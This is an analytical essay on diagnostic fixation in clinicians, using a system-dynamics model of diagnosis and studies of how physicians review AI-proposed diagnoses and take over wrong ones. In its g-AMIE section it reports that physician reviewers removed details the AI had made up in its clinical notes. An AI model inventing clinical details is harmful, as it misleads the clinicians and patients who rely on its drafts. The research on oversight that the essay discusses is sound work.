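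The lower figure for experienced physicians supports the theory's claim that experts find out sooner when they are wrong. But Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) found no link between level of training and accuracy when they studied how willing medical students, residents and senior physicians were to change their leading diagnosis when contrary information arrived.

### Thirty-nine residents and a blocked tube

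For her doctoral thesis, *Into the big muddy and out again*, Rudolph (2003) watched 39 advanced anaesthesia trainees deal with the same emergency in a simulated operating room.

The patient was a computer-controlled mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. The resident took over her anaesthetic and soon saw her blood oxygen falling. The machine was not getting enough air into her lungs because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. No other treatment would help for long until the resident cleared it. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle relaxant could have caused the same problem, but there was evidence against each of them.

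The slides *Doing System Dynamics Collaboratively w/Social Scientists*, by Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, reproduce a minute from one session. The resident suspected bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways that occurs in asthma, and the patient had a history of asthma. A helper injected adrenaline. The surgeon asked whether the patient was getting better, and the resident replied, "Not at the moment." Shortly afterwards, although her oxygen saturation had fallen from 89% to 88%, the resident still favoured bronchospasm and said, "She's just starting to turn the corner."

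From what the residents said and did, Rudolph sorted them into four groups. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, report these averages:

| | Stalled | Fixated | Jumping between diagnoses | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Resolved the airway problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
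| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different diagnoses considered | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

The stalled residents could hardly form a diagnosis and so did almost nothing. The fixated ones quickly found a plausible diagnosis and kept returning to it. Most of them repeated one treatment instead of moving on to the next step, which might have shown them they were wrong.

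The largest group did the opposite, thinking of more diagnoses than anyone else but leaving each one before testing it properly. Rudolph called this "diagnostic vagabonding", after a pattern that the psychologist Dietrich Dörner had seen in public officials. None of the 17 residents who did this most solved the problem, although earlier researchers had generally recommended considering more possibilities as the cure for fixation.

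The adaptive residents considered almost as many diagnoses but worked through more of the standard steps for each, which let them rule some out. For instance, a doctor who suspects a blocked tube can try to pass something down it, which settles the question better than more thought would.

The number of successes is uncertain. Morrison and colleagues write that nine residents correctly diagnosed the problem, but their table lists only seven who resolved it. They do not explain the difference, though two residents may have made the right diagnosis without clearing the tube in time.

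The averages also don't independently confirm that the four groups exist. Rudolph formed the groups from the residents' statements and actions, so they would be expected to differ in how often they returned to a diagnosis or how many treatments they tried. The study does show that competent doctors can fail in opposite ways in the same emergency. Rudolph concluded that they lacked the ability to reflect and communicate under pressure, rather than technical knowledge.

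### A model of the emergency

To explain how the same case could produce such different behaviour, Morrison, Rudolph and John Carroll built the computer model of diagnosis mentioned earlier. It runs three processes at once.

The simulated doctor always has a leading diagnosis and one alternative. She gives each a plausibility between 0 and 1, which is how likely she thinks it is to be right. In the theory's terms, the leading diagnosis is her current frame, and she reframes when the alternative becomes more plausible.

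The doctor starts by working through the standard steps for her leading diagnosis, and each step reveals cues. The first steps reveal little, but as she completes more, the cues increasingly show whether the diagnosis is correct.

She also interprets the cues, and the more plausible she finds her diagnosis, the less weight she gives them. The remaining weight goes to her belief that she is right. A rise in plausibility therefore lowers the weight on new cues, which makes her next assessment more favourable and raises plausibility again. Morrison and colleagues call this the "self-fulfilling interpretation loop".

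Meanwhile, she develops an alternative diagnosis. It becomes more plausible while the patient's problem remains unsolved, but more slowly when she is confident in her leading diagnosis. Once the alternative is more plausible than the leading diagnosis, she switches to it, starts its treatment steps from the beginning and begins to develop another alternative.

These are the model's equations, with shorter symbols and with time in minutes:

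| Symbol | Meaning | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Share of action steps completed | dA/dt = (1 − A) / 8 |
| C | Cues available | C = S + A × (T − S) |
| W | Weight on cues | W = (1 − P)^k |
| N | Plausibility suggested by new cues | N = W × C + (1 − W) |
| P | Plausibility of the leading diagnosis | dP/dt = (N − P) / 2 |
| Q | Plausibility of the alternative | dQ/dt = min(1, 2 − 2P) × (1 − Q) / 4 |

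T is 1 if the leading diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong. S is the plausibility the diagnosis had when it took the lead, which is 0.5 for the first diagnosis. A and Q start at 0. At a switch, P and S both take Q's current value, and then A and Q return to 0.

In *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking*, Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2007) set the pace of acting at 8 minutes, updating beliefs at 2 minutes and cultivating alternatives at 4 minutes. They chose 8 minutes because it matched the number of steps and diagnoses that residents got through in about 25 minutes. They assumed that people update their beliefs faster than they act, and put cultivating alternatives between the two.

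The exponent k, called the effect of plausibility on cue interpretation, sets the strength of the loop. When k is 0, the doctor always gives the cues full weight. If she finds her diagnosis 70% plausible, she gives them a weight of 55% when k is 0.5 and 30% when k is 1.

### A wrong diagnosis dropped, and the same one kept

Two simulated doctors start with the same wrong diagnosis and differ only in k, which is moderate (0.5) for one and strong (1) for the other. Morrison and colleagues used these values for their adaptive and fixated cases.

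Both doctors become more confident before they have learned anything. P and C both start at 0.5. The moderate doctor gives the cues a weight of √0.5, or 0.71, so her new assessment is 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29, or about 0.65. The strong doctor gives them a weight of 0.5, so her new assessment is 0.75.

| Minute | Cues (both doctors, until a switch) | Moderate: leading | Moderate: alternative | Strong: leading | Strong: alternative |
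|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.30 | Dropped at 3.9 | Now leading | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.18 | – | – | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.93 | 0.84 |

By minute 3, the cues have fallen to 0.34. The moderate doctor still gives them a weight of 0.65, so her new assessment is 0.576, slightly below her current belief of 0.582. Her confidence begins to fall while the alternative continues to rise, and the two cross less than a minute later.

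The strong doctor has the same cues but gives them a weight of only 0.27. Her new assessment is 0.82, above her current belief of 0.73, so she has become more confident in the diagnosis after seeing evidence against it.

When k is 1, no cue can lower the plausibility of the leading diagnosis. W then equals 1 − P, so the difference between the new assessment and the current belief simplifies to N − P = C × (1 − P). Neither factor can be negative, so N is never less than P. Even entirely contrary cues would only stop the plausibility from rising.

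Only the alternative can then displace the diagnosis, and it grows slowly because she is so confident. Morrison and colleagues describe this simulated doctor as completely confident and never moving on. She doesn't move on during the 25-minute exercise, but if the equations ran longer, her confidence would level off at about 0.93 and the alternative would overtake it at around minute 50, long after the patient would have run out of oxygen.

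The moderate doctor then rejects two more wrong diagnoses, at about 9 and 15 minutes. In these simulations, the correct diagnosis is always the fourth that the doctor considers, which matches the most common order among Rudolph's residents. When she reaches it, the cues and the loop both raise its plausibility, which is about 0.96 by minute 25.

### When the loop is too weak

A doctor with a weak loop (k = 0.15) pays close attention to the cues. She drops her first three diagnoses after about 2.6, 5.1 and 7.5 minutes, much sooner than the moderate doctor. She then reaches the correct diagnosis but drops it too, at about minute 12.

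The correct diagnosis was still becoming more plausible when she abandoned it. She had completed only 43% of the treatment steps, so the confirming cues had not yet built up, and the next diagnosis gained plausibility faster. This reproduces the behaviour of the residents who jumped between diagnoses. A modest bias towards the current diagnosis would have kept her on it long enough to find out it was right.

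Acting quickly can make up for a weak loop. Morrison and colleagues ran this case 11 times, varying the time needed for treatment steps from 1 minute to 16. Doctors who acted fast enough confirmed the correct diagnosis, while slower ones rejected it. Near the threshold between these two results, a small difference in speed could change the outcome.

The threshold depends on how strong the loop is and how quickly new ideas arrive. With a stronger loop, the doctor does not need to act as fast. If alternatives gain plausibility very quickly, she has to act fast almost regardless of the loop. The later slides add the boundary on the other side. In their charts, jumping occurs at values of k between 0.1 and 0.3 when action is slow, fixation occurs between 0.8 and 1, and diagnosis succeeds in the wide region between them.

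Advice to doubt a diagnosis more could therefore help a doctor near the upper boundary and harm one near the lower boundary. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people out of fixation may lead them to jump between diagnoses, which was already a more common failure than fixation in Rudolph's study.

### How much the model explains

The authors built the model to reproduce Rudolph's four groups, so its success in doing so doesn't test the model. They adjusted its settings by comparing its output with the behavior of those 39 residents, and they have not tried to predict how other doctors would behave in a different emergency. They acknowledge this and describe the model as a source of ideas about theory rather than an exact representation.

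Several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Morrison and colleagues note that they could create fixation by strengthening the loop or by slowing the arrival of new hypotheses. The slides show an early version from January 2007 that produced fixation by giving the doctor more confidence in each new diagnosis from the start. An observer who sees a doctor cling to a wrong diagnosis cannot tell which mechanism is responsible, yet each needs a different remedy.

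The simulated fixation is also simpler than real fixation. The simulated doctor keeps her first diagnosis throughout, whereas the 11 fixated residents considered an average of 3.8 diagnoses and kept returning to a favourite. In the simulations, the doctor never returns to a diagnosis she has dropped.

The equation for N treats a cue that the doctor ignores as if it had confirmed her diagnosis. A more neutral assumption would be that an ignored cue leaves her belief unchanged, which means replacing the last term, 1 − W, with (1 − W) × P. With that change, the plausibility of a wrong first diagnosis falls from the start, and the strong doctor gives it up within about three minutes. In this model, then, fixation requires the doctor to count contrary facts in her favour, not just ignore them.

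The physicians in the 2012 experiment did something like this when they read neutral findings as support for their leading diagnosis, and they did so more strongly as their belief grew. This is independent evidence for the loop, but it does not show how strong the loop is, because the experiment measured ratings on paper, not k for a doctor treating a patient. Morrison and colleagues called earlier research "surprisingly silent" on the exact relation between plausibility and the weight people give to cues. Unlike the data/frame theory, the model lets us predict how much contrary evidence a diagnosis will survive, but only if we already know the doctor's k.

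## What the theory predicts when a machine supplies the diagnosis

Klein's group built the data/frame theory by studying people who had worked out explanations for themselves, and made no predictions about diagnoses from AI. The five predictions below are inferences from what the group wrote about people's own hypotheses, so if one fails, the inference may be wrong rather than the theory.

### Can a tool hand over a frame?

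The 2007 Army report briefly considered software. Developers were offering intelligence analysts tools that condensed large amounts of raw data into a summary, such as a chart of who communicates with whom. Sieck and colleagues expected some of these tools to be useful, but thought it was a mistake to believe that the tools could "directly transmit understanding (frames) to the analyst". A tool changes the data analysts see, but they always use their own frames to interpret and question it.

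Unlike a chart, an AI that proposes a diagnosis states a conclusion, but the clinician still supplies the frame. The word "rosacea" means little to someone who has never studied skin disease, while a dermatologist who reads it thinks of flushing, middle-aged patients and bumps without blackheads. In the theory's terms, the AI's diagnosis works as an anchor, a fact that brings a frame to mind. Saying that an AI gives a clinician a frame is shorthand for this.

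Sieck and colleagues inferred the claim from their model and did not test it. If the claim is right, the theory does not cover a reviewer who approves "acne" without thinking about acne, because that reviewer has no frame to fixate on. Another theory would need to explain the approval.

### What changes for the reviewer

A reviewer who receives the diagnosis "heart attack" from an AI did not choose its anchors and may not know which facts produced it. The physician in the chest-pain case knew what to recheck because she knew that her first diagnosis rested on the pain and the heart tracing. The reviewer can find facts that support the AI's diagnosis, but the AI's output may have depended on different ones.

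The reviewer also has fewer expectancies. A physician who orders a troponin test because she suspects a heart attack expects the level to rise and will notice if it doesn't. A reviewer who gets the finished diagnosis knows what heart attacks are generally like but has not built up detailed expectations about this patient. She can still form them if she takes the time to elaborate the frame herself.

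Finally, the clinician has to judge the AI that supplied the diagnosis. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023), which builds on the data/frame theory, describes two parallel lines of reasoning. The clinician explains the patient's symptoms using hypotheses about disease, and explains the AI's output using hypotheses about how the system works. A fact that contradicts the diagnosis may therefore make her doubt the diagnosis, the fact or the AI.

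The six activities do not include judging a source, though one of the Army project's interviews shows that it can matter. The interview was with the major who had to work out why the Afghan governor was meeting America's adversaries. A junior officer from another unit questioned the governor, who hinted that he dealt with everyone in the region. The major gave little weight to the officer's interpretation, partly because of the officer's rank. Later that month the major met the governor together with a senior leader whose expertise he trusted. The leader concluded that the governor was building bridges between factions, and the major adopted that explanation. The major had also now heard the governor himself, so it is unclear how much of the change came from trust in the leader.

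### Five predictions

The theory predicts that a diagnosis seen early will influence which facts the reviewer looks for. Sieck and colleagues hold that the first anchors affect which frame a person adopts, and that the frame guides what the person looks for next. A reviewer who reads "acne" would then look for blackheads, and one who reads "rosacea" would ask about flushing. To test this, an experimenter has to show reviewers different diagnoses for the same patient and let them choose which facts to request. If they request the same facts whichever diagnosis they see, the prediction fails.

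If it succeeds, the result will not support Klein's theory alone. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) reaches similar conclusions from an older account of sensemaking by the organisational theorist Karl Weick. It proposes that the order in which people see explanations affects how they understand an AI model, and that explanations do harm when they come before people have had a chance to reflect.

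A wrong diagnosis should be harder to drop the earlier reviewers see it, because it can affect how they interpret more of the findings. The family physicians who read neutral findings as support for their leading diagnosis show how this could happen. If reviewers dropped a wrong diagnosis equally often whether they saw it before or after the findings, that would count against the prediction. A correct diagnosis should also be less persuasive when it comes late, because the reviewer has already formed a frame. If clinician-first review prevented errors without losing any of the AI's correct diagnoses, the more likely reason would be that reviewers had examined the case more carefully.

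The theory predicts that expertise helps reviewers by giving them more expectations that a wrong diagnosis can violate. Experts should therefore catch more of the AI's errors when the case contains a fact that conflicts with something only an expert would expect, and have little advantage when it contains no such fact. The prediction fails if experts do no better when such a fact is present, or if their advantage is just as large without one. The second result would suggest that the advantage comes from general scepticism or some other skill. Sieck and colleagues also describe a study of working biologists by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, which suggests that experience can make people too ready to reject a hypothesis. The more experienced scientists gave up hypotheses more readily, but the most experienced sometimes threw out good data that confirmed them. Reviewers with the same tendency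 might reject correct AI diagnoses.

When the AI gives reasons for its diagnosis, reviewers should find it easier to explain away contrary facts. An app that adds "small blackheads may not show in phone photographs" gives the reviewer a knowledge shield, an argument for dismissing the absence of blackheads in the photographs. The prediction fails if reviewers who see reasons drop wrong diagnoses more often than those who see only the name of a disease. It is the least secure of the five predictions, because a reason can also create an expectancy. If the app mentions blackheads on the forehead and the photographs show none, the reviewer has a specific mismatch to notice. The theory doesn't specify which effect will be stronger. A sharper test would compare two explanations of equal length, only one of which accounts for the contrary fact. Reviewers who see that explanation should keep the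 wrong diagnosis more often.

The last prediction is that reviewers will correct a wrong AI diagnosis more often when they are given a rival diagnosis than when they are only warned that the AI may be wrong. A warning gives them a reason to doubt the AI but no alternative to consider, and Klein's group suspected that people need a competing frame in order to search for contrary evidence. The prediction fails if the warning leads to as many corrections as the rival diagnosis. Reviewers may simply copy a rival that happens to be correct, so an experimenter should also try wrong rivals and count how often reviewers reach the right diagnosis when nobody has named it.

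An earlier experiment by Dunbar, which Sieck and colleagues also describe, gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Dunbar's participants started with a wrong hypothesis about how genes control other genes, one that the biologists Monod and Jacob had once held. They then ran simulated experiments whose results contradicted it. Participants who kept looking for support for the hypothesis never found the real mechanism, while those who set out to explain the unexpected results tended to find it, although nobody had offered them a rival hypothesis. However, they had changed their goal on their own, and a warning may not lead people to do that.

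### What an AI proposal shifts in the fixation model

Morrison and colleagues' model has four settings that an AI's proposal could plausibly change.

| Setting | Value for the unaided doctor | Likely change for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting plausibility of the diagnosis | 0.5 | Higher, if the AI has a good record |
| Strength of the self-fulfilling loop (k) | 0.5 when moderate, 1 when strong | Unknown |
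| Time needed for action steps | 8 minutes | Longer, if the reviewer only reads and approves |
| Time needed to develop an alternative | 4 minutes | Longer if an answer on the screen stops the search, shorter if the AI lists rivals |

The starting plausibility strongly affects how long the simulated doctor keeps a wrong diagnosis. A reviewer who knows that the AI is right 80% of the time has good reason to start at 0.8. With a moderate loop and all other settings unchanged, the doctor who dropped a wrong diagnosis after 3.9 minutes keeps it for about 9.3 minutes if she starts at 0.8, and about 11.9 if she starts at 0.95. Her bias, k, is unchanged, but the model gives cues less weight when confidence is high, so reasonable trust in the AI also makes her slower to learn that it is wrong.

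A reviewer who only reads a form takes no action steps, so no new cues appear. In the model, her confidence still climbs from 0.80 towards 0.96, because the equations treat ignored cues as confirmation.

An AI's diagnosis could weaken or strengthen the loop. Reviewers might defend it less keenly than their own, which would lower k, or they might explain away contrary facts more readily because they trust the machine, which would raise k.

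The model does not support the prediction about rivals and warnings. A reviewer who initially finds the wrong diagnosis 0.8 plausible drops it after 9.3 minutes. She drops it after about 7 minutes if the screen also shows a rival that she finds 0.5 plausible, and after about 5.7 if a warning instead lowers her initial plausibility to 0.6. Other values would change the order. The comparison is also biased against showing a rival, because the simulated doctor always has an alternative developing in the background. A real reviewer may have none, and naming a rival is supposed to give her one.

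### Three other explanations

Reviewers might approve wrong diagnoses because checking takes effort. Miller cites several studies in which most participants did not engage mentally with an AI's explanations, and saw the same thing when expert board-game players used an AI assistant. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, which Miller also cites, participants least liked the designs that forced them to think, such as having to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. The researchers attributed this to people's reluctance to exert mental effort. If effort is the reason, reviewers don't read the fact that contradicts the diagnosis, and a log of the pages they opened would show this. Putting the fact where they can't miss it should help, and the content of the AI's reasons should hardly matter. Neither prediction holds for a fixated reviewer, who has already explained the fact away.

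Miller uses "fixation" for any search that supports one hypothesis without considering others, and applies it to both over-reliance and under-reliance. That definition is too broad to distinguish a reviewer who explains away conflicting facts from one who is saving effort.

Reviewers might instead defer to the AI because it is usually right. A rational reviewer keeps a diagnosis more often when the AI's record is better and less often when the contrary finding is stronger. Seeing the AI's diagnosis doesn't change how she rates what a finding shows, and once she has all the facts, her decision doesn't depend on when the diagnosis appeared. Fixation predicts that seeing the diagnosis will shift her ratings and that its timing will shift her final decision.

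People may also discount advice, giving other people's opinions less weight than their own. If reviewers treat an AI as an adviser, they should drop its wrong diagnoses more easily than their own, but also reject too many of its correct ones. This resembles algorithm aversion, which Miller describes as rejecting a machine's output when the same answer from a person would have been acceptable. An experimenter can separate the two by telling some reviewers that a diagnosis came from a machine and others that the same diagnosis came from a colleague. Advice discounting should make both groups less likely to accept the diagnosis, while algorithm aversion should affect only the group told it came from a machine.

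| Explanation | What happens to the contrary fact | Effect of showing a wrong diagnosis early | Best way to get more corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame fixation | Reviewer sees it and explains it away | Harder to drop | Offer a rival diagnosis |
| Saving effort | Reviewer never looks at it | Less checking | Make the fact quick to check |
| Rational deference | Reviewer gives it its proper weight | None, once all the facts are in | Provide stronger evidence |
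| Discounting advice | Reviewer lets it outweigh the AI | Easier to accept, with no opinion yet to compete | Little needed, since the main error is rejecting correct diagnoses |

Timing alone can't separate fixation from saving effort, because an early answer could encourage either.

### When keeping the diagnosis is right

To distinguish fixation from rational deference, we need to know when a reviewer is justified in keeping the AI's diagnosis. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, so the odds are four to one in its favour. The reviewer then finds something that is three times as likely under a rival diagnosis as under the AI's. This divides the odds by three, to four to three, which leaves a 57% chance that the AI is right. Each further independent finding of the same strength divides the odds by three again.

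| AI's record | No contrary finding | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| Right 95% of the time | 95% | 86% | 68% | 41% |

The diagnosis becomes more likely wrong than right after two contrary findings with the less accurate AI, and after three with the more accurate one. A reviewer who keeps the more accurate AI's diagnosis after two contrary findings may look fixated to an observer who knows the true diagnosis, but she has chosen the more probable one. She should still consider the alternative, because a 14% chance of a torn aorta is ample reason to order a scan, even if a heart attack remains the leading diagnosis.

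The findings have to be independent. If a patient reports flushing in the questionnaire and again in a message, the reviewer has only one finding.

She must also avoid counting a finding again if the AI has already used it. The 80% record describes how often the AI is right after it has analyzed the photographs. If the photographs show no blackheads and the AI still proposes acne, other features have usually outweighed their absence. Suppose the AI proposes acne for 100 patients and is right about 80. The photographs show no blackheads in 20 of the 100 cases, and the AI is right in 15 of those 20. The missing blackheads lower the chance of acne from 80% to 75%. A reviewer who divided the odds by three would arrive at 57% and overrule the AI too readily.

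If the AI gives a reliable probability for each patient, based on all the facts it has, the reviewer should not adjust that probability because of those same facts. She can improve on it with information the AI lacked, such as the answer to a question that wasn't in the app, or with evidence that the AI misread a photograph.

### How accurate diagnostic AI has become

An 80% record is no longer hypothetical, at least in simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through cases one step at a time. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system gets a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to an answer. One program reveals results from the full case record, or makes up realistic ones where the record has none.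 Another scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. MAI-DxO chooses each step by simulating a panel of clinical experts, and it updates its working hypotheses as results come in, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A preprint of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), had put the system at about 80% on the difficult cases, four times the physicians' score. The physicians were generalists working alone,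 and a team of specialists might have done much better.

Given these scores, a physician's disagreement with the system may by itself be a weak reason to overrule it. Suppose that a physician and the system diagnose the emergency cases separately, that their errors are unrelated, and that they never give the same wrong answer. They would disagree on about 62% of cases. The system would be right in 68% of those disagreements, the physician in 15%, and neither in the rest. A specific finding that the system was never given, however, could be a strong reason to overrule it.

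The physicians in the study never saw the system's diagnoses, so the study did not test how they would review them. Microsoft next plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That study will test the system's accuracy on real patients, but not whether physicians can tell when it is wrong.

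## Whether reviewers take over a wrong AI diagnosis

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians take over a wrong AI diagnosis (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

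Three physicians who did not know who had received which advice scored the answers. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The trial's preprint gives these results:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
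| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages understate the effect of the errors, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. If physicians in that group did as well as the control group on the three cases with sound recommendations, only about 62% of their first-choice diagnoses were right on the other three. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the physicians who consulted it, those physicians were right about 41 percentage points less often on the three altered cases than the control-group physicians who consulted it.

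Part of that gap reflects the help the control group got from ChatGPT's correct recommendations. A physician who noticed a planted error and rejected the advice still had to solve the case unaided, while a physician in the control group could read the correct answer. Because every participant was offered AI advice, the trial can't separate the harm from wrong advice from the loss of correct advice.

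*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) reports experiments with 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians. Both the novices and the experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice, so wrong advice led some physicians away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors lowered scores "by inducing automation bias". Lahore University of Management Sciences registered the trial as *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, with the stated aim of measuring that bias. But scores could have fallen because physicians never checked the advice, explained away a symptom that didn't fit or reasonably deferred to the model.

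The answer sheets might help to tell these physicians apart, since physicians earned marks for evidence both for and against a diagnosis. A physician who had explained a symptom away would probably have written it down, perhaps with the reason for dismissing it. The main result hides this difference because it combines the marks for opposing evidence with all the others in a single percentage.

### Wound photographs

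Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) studied a much simpler judgement in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*. They asked 223 physicians and nurses whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, which is skin softened by moisture. The participants first judged images without AI, then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong. Each person made six decisions in the second phase, for a total of 1,338.

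The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with a wrong one. Kücking and colleagues describe this as "ten times more likely" to decide correctly, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier paper by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues that seems to analyse the same experiment, provides figures for estimating the probabilities. Its 210 participants went along with about 39% of the wrong recommendations, with "not sure" counted as half. If they were right about the other 61%, odds ten times as high mean that they were right about 94% of the time with correct recommendations, about one and a half times as often as with wrong ones.

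Overall, the AI made no clear difference compared with the first phase. It helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and according to the earlier paper, it was wrong for half the images.

The researchers had told participants to expect recommendations but not that these could be incorrect, so deference to the software is a plausible explanation for the result. Suppose a nurse is 75% sure that a wound is not macerated, so the odds are three to one against maceration. She assumes that the software is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is correct. When it reports maceration, she should multiply the odds in favour by nine, which makes them three to one for maceration. She changes her answer and is wrong. Her reasoning was sound given what she believed about the software, but the software was less accurate in this experiment than she assumed.

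The evidence on trust is mixed. In the earlier paper, participants who rated the system as more useful had agreed with more of its wrong answers, which fits deference. But they gave those ratings after the task, so agreeing with the system may have made it seem more useful. The 2026 analysis found no significant effect of trust on accuracy. That doesn't rule out deference, because trusting the system would raise accuracy when it was right and lower it when it was wrong, and these effects could cancel out.

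This experiment provides little evidence about frames, because the participants judged one visible feature of a photograph, with no history to fit together and no further facts to request. It shows that clinicians often adopt an AI's wrong answer even when they have all the information they need, but not that they start to see the patient differently.

### Drafts that physicians sign

In ordinary practice, nobody plants errors, and the reviewer receives a draft that is usually good. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement with a Google system called g-AMIE. In 60 scenarios, the system interviewed patient actors by text chat. It was instructed not to give the patient a diagnosis, and instead drafted a clinical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and a message to the patient.

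Primary care physicians with a median of 12 years' experience then reviewed each draft next to the full chat transcript. They could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, two groups of clinicians did the same interviews and wrote the same documents. The reviewers did not know whether a draft came from the AI or from a person.

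| Who wrote the draft | First-choice diagnosis correct | Message sent, with or without edits | Sent in cases with a wrong first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 49 of 60 | 56 of 60 | At least 7 |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 38 of 60 | 56 of 60 | At least 18 |
| Early-career physicians | 32 of 60 | 48 of 60 | At least 16 |

The last column follows from the other two. The AI's first choice was wrong in 11 cases and the reviewers held back only four messages, so they sent at least seven messages in which the first choice was wrong.

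The reviewers sent as many messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants as from the AI, although the clinicians' leading diagnosis was wrong in twice as many cases. We can therefore learn very little from a 93% acceptance rate about whether reviewers catch mistakes. The agreement rule in Utah's acne pilot has the same weakness. The messages counted in the last column were not necessarily harmful, however, because the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the AI's list in 55 of the 60 cases, and a message can recommend the right test even when the leading diagnosis is wrong.

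The reviewers could also correct a diagnosis before sending the message, but they seldom improved one. Independent physicians who compared the AI's notes before and after editing judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in four cases and worsened them in 13.

The reviewers still put work into the drafts. Reviewing took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Across all three groups of drafts, the reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections. They removed details that the AI had made up, advised more urgent care and shortened its long notes, often by cutting its justification for the diagnoses. In the theory's terms, advising more urgent care elaborates the AI's frame, while shortening a note leaves it unchanged.

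Reviewers who corrected small details had clearly read the draft, so the simplest effort explanation, that reviewers approve diagnoses unread, doesn't fit. They may still have avoided the hardest part, working out the diagnosis again from the transcript. The study can't settle this because the reviewers never recorded their own diagnoses. A reviewer who agreed with the AI after careful thought and one who never considered an alternative would both have sent the message.

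The reviewers also had few ways to pursue a doubt. In interviews afterwards, they said the system gave them too little flexibility to contact the patient directly. For example, a physician who suspected a torn aorta could not simply ask whether the pain had started suddenly.

### The PreA trial

A large trial with real patients seems to point the other way. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to the chatbot on a phone before their appointment, some with help from staff. It asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist, with suggested tests and one to three possible diagnoses. It was designed to give evidence for and against each diagnosis. The other patients saw the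 specialist without using the chatbot.

Tao and colleagues worried that specialists would adopt the chatbot's assessments without thinking for themselves. They took a random sample of 876 clinical notes and trained a program to tell which came from patients who had used PreA. The program did little better than chance, with a score of 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect (P = 0.81). They call this result "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's content.

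The evidence is weaker than that. The researchers had the specialists read the report on the patient's phone specifically to prevent copying into the notes, but a specialist could still read "gastritis" and type it into the record in her usual style.

The program was also poor at detecting diagnoses borrowed from the chatbot. The researchers had assigned patients at random, so both groups should have had much the same mix of diseases. If the chatbot led some specialists to write "gastritis" instead of "ulcer" and others to do the reverse, the two groups' notes would still look alike. The researchers separately compared diagnoses, tests and treatments, but only by how many of each a note listed, so replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one would not have changed the count.

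Other results from the trial suggest that specialists did use the chatbot's diagnoses. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. Tao and colleagues also compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the note blank, so the diagnoses agreed in more than 90% of the cases that could be compared.

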